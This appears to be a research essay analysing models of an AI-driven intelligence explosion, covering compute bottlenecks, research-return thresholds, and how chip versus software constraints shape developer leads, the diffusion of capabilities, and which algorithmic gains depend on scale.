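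Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which would leave the early stages of an explosion mostly unaffected. The table suggests a somewhat larger effect. With a thousandfold increase in labor, research would go 32 times as fast at ρ = 0 but only 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2. Allowing for compute bottlenecks, Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute would rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate substitutability from data on four AI companies, but their results were inconclusive.

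### Why the ceiling depends on the starting point

The ceiling is a multiple of today's pace, but the same formula applies from any starting point. If an AI company had all of today's chips but only one slow-thinking researcher, its managers would calculate, with a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.5, that adding talent could speed up their research at most fourfold. Real companies, with far more researchers, are clearly much more than four times as fast as that company would be.

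The natural defense is that the managers would be using the wrong value of a, the weight of compute at the starting point. At a company with one researcher and a huge number of idle chips, more compute would be almost worthless, so the correct a would be close to zero and the ceiling very high. Setting a to 0.5 today assumes that compute and labor are about equally scarce. This has some support, since AI companies pay very high salaries while their researchers ask for more chips. But the ceiling is very sensitive to a. At ρ = −0.5, it is 16 if a is 0.25, 4 if a is 0.5, and only 1.8 if a is 0.75.

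Past growth in compute makes a strongly negative ρ harder to defend. If compute per researcher has grown 10,000-fold since the early 2010s, and compute and labor are in balance today, then at ρ = −0.5 compute would have had 100 times the weight of labor at the start of that period, and hiring more researchers would have been nearly useless. It would also be a remarkable coincidence for the two to come into balance just now.

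Defenders of the ceiling can avoid this problem by redefining K as the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. That number has changed much less, because the training runs grew too. The disagreement is then about whether research needs experiments of that size.

### A threshold in benchmark points

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid choosing a formula for how labor and compute combine. They measure how strongly each step of the loop responds to the one before, using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. AI progress accelerates without any growth in chips or human labor if

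(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the same idea as r. If algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, the return equals efficiency's growth rate divided by effort's. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, based on a 2024 estimate for language models. They assume that research effort also triples, because staff numbers and computing capacity have both grown at about that rate. This gives a return of ln(3)/ln(3) = 1.

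The model measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many AI benchmarks on a single scale. Across past AI models, the score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The model assumes that doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises the score as much as doubling training compute.

Nobody has measured the middle term, x, directly, so they calculate how large it would need to be. The condition becomes 1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x must exceed about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index would have to make research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise research productivity by at least that much.

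They then estimate how much AI has raised engineers' productivity so far. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported being about four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold of 15 percent. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

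The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions and engineering is only part of research. Correcting it would lower the 9 percent. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the condition depends on the gain from the next point. If the last 8 of the 16 points had produced the entire fourfold gain, the recent rate would be about 17 percent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the rate is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

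The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on the return to research. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency growth that include improvements beyond basic training range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year. A 10-fold rate would double the return and cut the threshold to about 7 percent, which the inferred 9 percent would exceed. Even the estimate that Chan and colleagues use, a doubling of training efficiency every 4.5 months, would lower it to about 9 percent. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort were growing tenfold a year while efficiency only tripled, the threshold would be about 32 percent. Estimating the return by dividing efficiency growth by effort growth also works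 only when both rates are steady, and an AI-driven acceleration would make them unsteady.

The 6.5-point figure has the strongest data behind it, but it comes from models trained with different amounts of compute. If algorithms help more at larger scales, improving them on a fixed stock of chips could raise the score by less.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the middle term from spending, which makes chips matter again. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, the gain from one more point should equal the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers multiplied by γ, which measures how much a more capable AI is worth compared with more copies of the same one. Older estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 it would have to spend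 the whole budget. Companies don't publish this share, but experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A self-sustaining loop may therefore require a large shift from running experiments to running AI researchers, which is possible only if each idea needs fewer experiments.

An acceleration could also start and then stall. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute use to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind because they think AI will help most where it can easily check its results, such as in making finished models run faster.

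### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

The models so far treat a better AI as equivalent to more copies of a worse one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute.

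Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that only people can do still limit the pace of research. If AI can do half of all research tasks, then with Tadepalli's central values even unlimited AI labor would raise research capacity only about sixfold. If it can do 90 percent, the limit is several hundredfold. This limit resembles the ceiling in Davidson's formula, except that it rises as AI becomes able to do more tasks. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the supply of AI labor never grows.

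Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides annual log growth in efficiency (0.92) by annual log growth in research staff (0.86) and gets 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli starts from the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which has recently doubled about every 131 days, and uses the spread of task lengths in the same test to estimate that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. After removing the part of the trend that came from more compute, Tadepalli gets an r of 3.45.

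Capability therefore seems to be improving fast enough, while efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 percent of runs. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover conflicting published estimates. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of runs, which makes that finding more robust.

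The outcome then depends on how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run at a given level of performance. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. The evidence on the actual rate is poor. One estimate, based on the prices of open-weight models, is a 3.2-fold improvement each year, with a range of 1.5 to 6.8. Another, which counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale, is about 10 percent a year.

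The model also assumes that some tasks always remain for humans, and it counts superhuman research judgment only as an efficiency gain. Either assumption could make it underestimate what AI can do after full automation.

Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute used for experiments or training, so it doesn't address the objection that more researchers would soon run out of chips for experiments. If research can't do without experiments, that adds a third condition, and fewer than 49 percent of the runs would meet all three.

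## How the bottleneck would set leads and diffusion

A developer that wants ten times as many chips has to find someone who can make them or rent them out, but it may be able to get a rival's training method just by reading a paper or hiring the right person. This is the main reason to expect leads to last longer when chips limit progress than when software does.

### Why chips stay put and ideas spread

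*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identifies four properties that make chips easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models. Large clusters are hard to hide, since 20,000 H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts. Owners can keep other people off their chips, and can expel a hacker who gets in. Governments can count chips and measure their performance. Only a few firms can make advanced chips, so governments can restrict the supply at a few points.

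In October 2022, the United States banned the sale of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations and restricted the equipment for making them. Because chips cannot be copied like software, a Chinese developer has to obtain them illegally, rent them abroad or wait for a domestic industry to make them.

Ideas are different because any number of developers can use the same one at once. Once an idea is published, it is nearly impossible to control. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. But developers can still choose not to publish. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. According to Pilz and colleagues, secret methods now spread through leaks, employees who change companies, and independent discovery. Spies can also steal a model's trained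 parameters.

A developer that gets hold of an idea may still lack the compute to use it. The first developers to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, either had a lot of compute or had large grants from organisations that did. Serving a leading model to many users also takes thousands of chips.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that if all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data. Computing power is for sale, so it tends to go to those who are already wealthy, and governments can partly control it. Secret breakthroughs in algorithms are less predictable, and a single company or small group is more likely to make a critical one alone than to acquire most of the world's computing power.

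Openness can help either large or small players, depending on what is scarce. If hardware is scarce, sharing algorithms favours whoever can afford the most chips. If hardware is plentiful and only one insight is missing, sharing helps small groups compete with large ones. When everyone shares their findings, a group's chance of finding the last insight is roughly proportional to its size. When nobody shares, each group has to find every insight itself, which gives large groups a more than proportional advantage.

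This shows that the common-cause claim is incomplete. The bottleneck determines which input is worth having more of, but a developer leads only if it also has more of that input than its rivals. If chips limit progress, developers with equal chips get no lead over each other, and the same is true of developers who publish everything if software is the limit.

### What a head start is worth at different speeds

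An advantage in chips is naturally measured as a ratio, such as ten times as many chips, and an advantage from a secret as a length of time, such as six months before rivals find out. Faster progress affects the two advantages in opposite ways. The figures below are illustrative, not a forecast.

Davidson and colleagues put recent growth in training compute at 4.2-fold a year and improvement in algorithms at threefold, so effective compute grows about 12-fold a year. Suppose a leader has ten times as many chips as its rival and both use the same methods. The rival will reach the leader's present level in

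12 × log(10) ÷ log(12) ≈ 11 months

If effective compute grows 144-fold a year, which is 12-fold every six months, the same chip advantage is worth less than 6 months.

Now suppose the two have equal chips, but the leader keeps each new method secret for six months. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the leader's methods are 3^0.5 ≈ 1.7 times as efficient as its rival's. If they improve 100-fold a year, the leader's are 100^0.5 = 10 times as efficient.

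So faster progress makes a chip lead shorter, measured in months, and a software lead larger, measured in capability. The table compares the two kinds of lead, assuming compute grows fourfold a year in both cases and only the pace of software progress differs.

| | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 100-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute | 12-fold a year | 400-fold a year |
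| Tenfold chip advantage | 10-fold, or 11 months | 10-fold, or 4.6 months |
| Six-month software secret | 1.7-fold, or 2.7 months | 10-fold, or 4.6 months |

At the slower pace, the chips are worth far more than the secret. At the faster pace they are worth the same, and a developer with a six-month secret could match a rival with ten times its chips. (In the slower case the secret is worth less than six months because the rival's growing stock of chips helps it catch up to the leader's present level before the secret gets out.)

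This assumes that a secret still lasts six months when research goes much faster. It might, if secrets spread mainly when people change jobs, because hiring and notice periods won't speed up with the research. But if a rival can find the same method after a fixed amount of progress, a secret that lasts six months at the slower pace lasts only six weeks at the faster one, and still gives only a 1.7-fold advantage. Theft could be quick at any pace. A fast takeoff therefore gives large software leads if ideas spread mainly through job changes, and much smaller ones if rivals can rediscover or steal them.

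The chip advantage is steadier over short periods. New chip factories take years to build, so in a takeoff that lasts a year, developers have to rely mostly on chips that already exist. They could still rent or buy those chips from one another, and a government could pool several companies' chips.

### How falling costs help followers and leaders

Pilz and colleagues describe how capabilities can spread widely without the leader losing its place. In their model, a developer invests an amount of money i, which buys a compute budget b, which produces performance p:

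b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

The function f_h stands for how much computation a dollar buys, and f_a for how well algorithms turn computation into performance. Improving either one causes both the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect, which makes existing capabilities cheaper, can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the standard ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

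Suppose a large company at the frontier, a smaller company and an individual each have a fixed budget, and at first none of them can afford to train a model with some capability X. As costs fall, the large company gets X first, then the smaller company, and eventually the individual. But by then the same fall in costs has taken the two companies well beyond X.

The chips row of the common-cause table pairs stable leads with slow diffusion. In this example the lead is also stable, but X spreads as fast as costs fall. The lead depends instead on how the leader's budget compares with everyone else's.

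In practice, leaders can also increase their advantage. They spend more on each new model. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million, and training GPT-4 three years later reportedly cost up to $100 million. Leaders can also keep their best methods secret, and some design their own chips, which their staff can use earlier and more cheaply than outsiders can.

Performance ceilings, by contrast, help smaller developers catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now gains almost nothing, and small developers have caught up. A leader might still stay dominant if customers find it hard to switch or if it already has economies of scale. Nearly equal performance can also produce very unequal results in a contest such as financial trading, where a tiny advantage in speed can capture most of the profit.

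### Convergence between large and small budgets

Most measures of AI performance show diminishing returns to compute, even without a hard ceiling. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that these diminishing returns are strong enough to make small developers' models nearly as good as the best ones. It compares a "meek" model, whose developer has a small, constant budget, with a frontier model, whose developer increases its spending about 3.6-fold every year.

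Both developers benefit from cheaper hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold a year). The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the frontier developer's about 14-fold. The ratio between them increases forever. The gap in performance doesn't, if performance means loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls with effective compute C according to

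L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can remove. Suppose both developers start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. Their loss is then 0.85 above the floor, and it changes as follows.

| Years later | Frontier budget | Meek loss above floor | Frontier loss above floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
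| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years. With an older estimate of how loss responds to compute, it peaks after about ten years but still closes eventually. Capping the frontier developer's budget after five years also makes little difference, because by then extra compute reduces loss so little.

However, the meek developer is falling further behind in time and as a ratio of effective compute. After ten years, it needs about nine more years to reach the effective compute that the frontier developer already has. The gap is shrinking only in loss, so whether the meek developer is catching up depends on whether those last hundredths of a point of loss matter.

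Small differences in average loss might still matter. Gundlach and colleagues note that elementary arithmetic makes up a small part of human text, so a model that learns it gains a useful ability but improves its average loss only slightly. In a competitive game, an opponent can search for the situations that the weaker model handles badly. The argument also assumes that models learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. Developers now train models on data that other models generate, and they use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result applies to these methods.

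People who only want to run a model may catch up much faster than those who want to train one. On a fairly cautious estimate, the size of model that a fixed budget can run grows ninefold a year, and a model ten times larger takes about 100 times as much compute to train. People on a fixed budget can therefore soon afford to run the best existing model, provided its developer makes it available. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap to the best models had narrowed considerably for models in a fixed price range. When they compared models by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the data were inconclusive.

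### Which measures converge

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose authors include all three from the earlier paper, works out under what conditions this convergence happens. It calls a performance measure "meek" if the gap between two developers eventually shrinks to zero even though one developer's effective compute grows exponentially faster, and "mighty" if some gap always remains.

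They prove that any measure with an upper limit is meek, as long as more compute never lowers the score. On a test scored from 0 to 100, for example, both developers approach the same highest achievable score as their compute grows without limit, so the gap between their scores shrinks toward zero.

For measures with no upper limit, the boundary is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of effective compute. A measure that grows more slowly than this is meek, and one that grows at least as fast is mighty. (The theorem requires the measure's rate of growth relative to log log C to end up steadily rising or steadily falling, which rules out some oddly shaped curves.)

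To see why log log C is the boundary, suppose one developer's effective compute after t years is 4^t and the other's is 14^t. Taking the logarithm gives t × log 4 and t × log 14, and the gap between these grows every year. Taking the logarithm again gives

log t + log(log 4)

log t + log(log 14)

The term that depends on time is the same in both, so it cancels and leaves a constant gap of log(log 14 ÷ log 4). For a measure that grows even more slowly than log log C, the gap closes.

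Very few unlimited measures grow that slowly. In base 10, log log C is 1 when C is 10¹⁰ and reaches 2 only when C is 10¹⁰⁰. So a measure of AI performance will usually converge only if it has an upper limit. The same holds if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, though convergence takes longer.

The same ability can have one measure with a maximum and another without. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible. Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so the difference between a frontier model and a cheap one will eventually hardly matter to this engineer. The other wants to give the AI the longest possible task at some tolerable rate of failure. Task length has no limit, so the frontier model will keep its advantage for this use.

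An example with made-up numbers shows how much the two engineers can differ. Suppose a task has separate steps and a single mistake ruins it. The first engineer checks the work every ten steps, and the second wants the longest task with a 50 percent chance of success.

| | Chance of a mistake per step | Success over 10 steps | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model now | 1% | 90% | 69 steps |
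| Cheap model now | 2% | 82% | 34 steps |
| Frontier model later | 0.01% | 99.9% | 6,931 steps |
| Cheap model later | 0.1% | 99% | 693 steps |

Both engineers are judging the same models, but the first sees the gap fall from about 9 percentage points to less than 1, while the second sees it grow from 35 steps to over 6,000.

In chess, for example, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so anyone who wants to beat humans doesn't need a bigger computer. But a contest between two chess programs can still depend on which has more computing power.

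Export controls that restrict a rival's chips can therefore maintain a gap in a capability with no upper limit, but they only delay the rival when the capability has one. The same applies to dangerous capabilities. If the harm comes once a model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, a frontier developer can't keep that capability scarce forever by having more compute. If the harm instead depends on how many targets an attacker can hit, more compute may always help.

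These results describe the long run, and a takeoff may end before then. Even on a measure that converges, the gap first widens and can stay wide for years. Frontier developers can extend this period by keeping discoveries secret, although convergence still comes eventually if some progress continues to reach everyone. Scale-dependent algorithms, which help large training runs more than small ones, also delay convergence without preventing it, because they have the same effect as faster growth in the leader's compute. A leader whose revenue stops growing could not keep outspending its rivals at this rate, so the gap in compute might stop widening.

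None of this depends on whether chips or software limit progress. In the meek model, software improves threefold a year for everyone and developers differ only in spending, yet some capabilities converge and others don't. To predict how a capability will spread, an analyst therefore has to decide what counts as having it, as well as know the bottleneck.

### Software leads that depend on chips

The common-cause table has separate rows for chips and software, but software research uses chips too. If better software comes mainly from experiments, the developers with the most chips should also have the best software, and leads would follow chip holdings in both rows.

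This effect could become much stronger once AI does the research. Davidson and Houlden's growth model gives a rough idea of how much. A developer with ten times the chips can run ten times as many AI researchers and experiments, so its research effort is ten times as large. In the model, the pace of software progress rises with research effort to the power of 0.6, so if both developers start from the same software, the larger one improves its algorithms about four times as fast (10^0.6). If neither shares its discoveries, then by the time the smaller developer has made its algorithms ten times as efficient, the larger one has made its own about 10,000 times as efficient, even ignoring any acceleration. Its lead in effective compute has grown from 10-fold to about 10,000-fold, with no change in either developer's chips.

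The best reply is that many important ideas took little compute to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek used in the main training stage of two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute behind the experiments in each improvement's original paper. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, trained all their models on a single machine with eight chips.

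About half of the 36 improvements would have been possible on eight H100s, or with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2. A quarter needed almost no total compute, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could test them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, for example, a method for spreading training across chips, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow how fast rival countries improve their algorithms.

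The compute actually used was probably higher, because these estimates leave out failed experiments, most later tests at larger scale, and whatever closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have discovered and not published. But researchers with fewer chips would probably have designed experiments that needed less compute. The compute behind each improvement has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and if these trends continue, the typical improvement in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, which would put it out of reach of most universities. Training compute has been growing faster, at 4.2-fold a year, so the compute needed for a discovery is falling relative to that needed for a frontier training run.

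Barnett's evidence is good reason to doubt that software leads must follow chip holdings closely. A developer with few chips can make important discoveries, but it won't necessarily make as many as a developer with a thousand times more chips, which could run a thousand experiments of the same size at once. The larger developer is limited by how many ideas it has that are worth testing. If AI can supply those ideas, small experiments may favour whoever can run the most of them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* similarly argues that automated search should be especially good at finding improvements that work without extra compute, so organisations with a lot of compute may be best placed to find them. Barnett's evidence is therefore more convincing for research by humans than for research by AI.

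### Who would gain power in each kind of explosion

Davidson and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the one in the common-cause table. They expect power to be most concentrated if software progress alone is enough to cause an intelligence explosion, and most widely spread if the explosion also needs new chips and factories.

In a software explosion, the developer with the most chips and the best algorithms can reach more advanced capabilities first. Most AI compute and most frontier developers are in the United States, so the explosion would most likely happen there. If it were large enough, a single company could get far ahead of everyone else. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* likewise warns that a largely software-driven explosion makes it more likely that one company or government gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world.

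If progress also needs better chip technology, the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment gain influence, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If it needs many more factories, mining, construction and energy also become important. China and the Gulf states would be more likely to play a large part, because they can expand their industry quickly and have fewer regulations. Davidson and colleagues think authoritarian countries might have a general advantage here.

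Part of the disagreement is about how long other countries would have to build things the leader needs. A slow expansion of industry gives them a chance to do so, but a software explosion could finish before they have built anything. That would make existing chip holdings more important, even though chips weren't the bottleneck.

Someone defending the table could answer that power can be both concentrated and insecure, because the leading company's software might be very valuable but a spy could steal it. This is a reasonable point about diffusion, but it gives weaker support to the claim that leads are volatile. Suppose the smaller developer in the example above steals all of the leader's software after the lead has reached 10,000-fold. The lead falls to 10-fold, but the leader stays ahead because it still has ten times the chips. To overtake the leader, the smaller developer needs its own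 breakthrough that makes its methods more than ten times as effective as the leader's, and it has to keep that breakthrough secret.

We would expect breakthroughs that large if progress depends on rare and unpredictable insights, which is the scarcity meaning of "software-bound". If AI instead produces a steady flow of improvements, the developer with the most chips should usually stay ahead. The table therefore needs two software rows, one for scarce insights, where leads are volatile, and one for software as an engine of growth, where power is concentrated.

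### Direct effects between speed, leads and diffusion

The idea of a common cause has a precise form in the philosophy of science. Hans Reichenbach's principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2012) sets out, applies to two events A and B that happen together more often than they would by chance:

P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B)

If neither event causes the other, the principle holds that they have a common cause, C, which accounts for the connection. Once C is known, learning that A happened makes B no more or less likely:

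P(A and B, given C) = P(A, given C) × P(B, given C)

For example, a storm can cause both a power cut and a flooded road. If the storm fully explains both, then among nights with equally severe storms, power cuts shouldn't help predict floods.

Takeoff speed itself affects leads. Even if chips are the bottleneck in both cases, a tenfold chip advantage gives a lead of 11 months at one rate of growth and under 6 months at another. The principle therefore doesn't apply when A is a fast takeoff, B a short lead and C the bottleneck, because it requires that takeoff speed not affect leads.

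Measuring leads as ratios doesn't save the claim. A tenfold chip advantage is tenfold at any takeoff speed, but a six-month software secret is a 1.7-fold lead at one speed and a 10-fold lead at another, so the size of a software lead would then depend on takeoff speed. We could measure chip leads as ratios and secrets in months, but then we couldn't compare leads across the two rows of the table, which the claim requires.

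Leads can also affect takeoff speed. Bostrom gives the example of a safety measure that takes six months to design and test after the rest of an AI system is ready. A developer with a comfortable lead can wait for it. In a close race, waiting may let a less careful rival go first, so developers are more likely to continue at full speed. Diffusion can affect speed too. Sharing research saves developers from repeating each other's work, which should speed up progress, but it may also reduce their incentive to fund research.

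A defender can accept these effects and claim only that the bottleneck is one important cause of all three outcomes. This weaker claim is much easier to believe, because chips are harder to copy than ideas and the delays in making them slow some kinds of takeoff. But it loses the main appeal of the original claim, that a single fact about AI progress would be enough to predict the rest. To predict a lead, an analyst would also need to know how fast progress is, how long secrets last and how unequally the rivals are supplied with chips.

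## Experiments on where algorithmic gains come from

The growth models and most of the examples so far assume that a better method helps small and large training runs equally. If the best methods instead help mainly in large runs, much of what looks like software progress depends on chips. Researchers can test this by training small models with and without particular methods.

### Taking a modern model apart

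Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated from hundreds of published language models that better methods made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify which methods produced this gain.

Researchers took a small modern transformer and replaced its parts with older versions, one at a time. These parts included the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters during training and the method it uses to keep track of word order. For each replacement, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern parts reduced the compute needed by less than half, and some made almost no difference.

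The gains from separate changes also overlap. Multiplying them together predicts that a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced after 2017, but the measured figure with all the changes combined was 7.9 times. If two changes both make training steadier, for example, the second adds little once the first is in place.

Gundlach and colleagues then added other people's estimates for changes they hadn't tested: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, 3-fold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brings the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

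### An advantage that grows with compute

Their explanation is that some methods help more in larger training runs. They trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the transformers improved faster as compute grew. Loss above its floor scaled as compute to the power of −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. At these rates, a transformer needs about 1,700 times as much compute to halve its loss above the floor, and an LSTM about 31,000 times as much.

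The size of the gain therefore depends on the level of performance: it is 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. An early-style transformer, with four parts reverted to older forms, improved almost as steeply as the modern one, so nearly all of the change in slope came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

The other scale-dependent change corrected a rule for how much to increase model size and training data as compute grows. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models about 5.4 times larger and train them on only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, the "Chinchilla" study by Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The two rules give similar results at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but the older one wastes more and more compute in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues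 calculated the gain from the newer rule using published formulas and didn't test it.

Extending both trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, gives the following.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of size and data | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |
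| Total | About 3,360-fold | 11.7 | 100% |

The shares are calculated in logarithms because the gains multiply, so only their doublings can be added. The two scale-dependent changes supply 10.4 of the 11.7 doublings, or 88 percent. The remaining 12 percent still matters, because without it the total gain would fall to about 1,300-fold.

The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Better data might explain some of the gap, but so might errors in the extrapolation, which are probably large. The biggest runs used around 10¹⁷ operations, so the trend lines extend about 100,000-fold beyond the data. If the difference between the two slopes were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The LSTM's slope is especially uncertain because few researchers have studied how to tune LSTMs at larger sizes, and better tuning might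 bring the two slopes closer together. Some earlier studies found little difference in slope between designs, though one on speech models also found that transformers improved more steeply.

The experiments also cover only pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, and only methods up to 2023. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that later methods are scale-dependent too. Reinforcement learning, for example, can't teach much to a model that almost never succeeds. It also cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts designs keeps growing with compute, reaching 7-fold or 20-fold, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant 2-fold gain. If these points are right, the extrapolation understates how much progress depends on scale.

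### How growing compute can look like new ideas

Analysts can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually infer it by dividing capability (C) by training compute (T). Cunningham and colleagues show how this goes wrong using their extreme rule, C = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms. In their example, researchers have already found excellent methods (A = 1,000,000) but have little training compute.

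| Training compute (T) | Capability (C) | Inferred efficiency (C ÷ T) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |

Inferred efficiency rises 100-fold, although nobody has discovered anything.

Gundlach and colleagues measure a much weaker effect. In their fits, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, whereas inferred efficiency in the extreme rule grows tenfold. But the weaker effect causes the same problem. They consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all built the same way. These models' efficiency grows about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

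Cunningham and colleagues' other reading is that researchers found methods for large training runs because they expected compute to grow. Compute matters less on this reading. Researchers also could not test designs that needed more chips than anyone had.

Training a model to GPT-2's level now counts as a small run, and the time it takes has fallen 700-fold since 2019. This is some evidence that researchers can improve small runs too. But training time also falls when chips do the same arithmetic faster, and Gundlach and colleagues leave out that speedup because they count operations. This reading also doesn't explain the Kaplan rule, which was a mistake that did little harm until training runs got large.

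### Discovering methods and recognising them

A method that helps mainly at large scale can take little compute to invent but much more to recognise as useful. Multi-query attention, which greatly reduces the memory a model needs when it runs, dates from 2019. Its inventor tested it mainly on small models, where memory wasn't a problem, and developers adopted it widely only when models grew. Conversely, Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

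*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by Sanderson, Josephson and colleagues, divides methods into two groups. Compute-independent methods help about equally at every scale, while compute-dependent ones help little, or do harm, until the training run is large. The paper estimates from published results that the transformer made training 20 to 50 times as efficient and that mixture-of-experts designs made it 7 to 11 times as efficient. It classifies both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods it reviews each give less than a twofold gain.

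The researchers then tested several methods on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A figure below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Group | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
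| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

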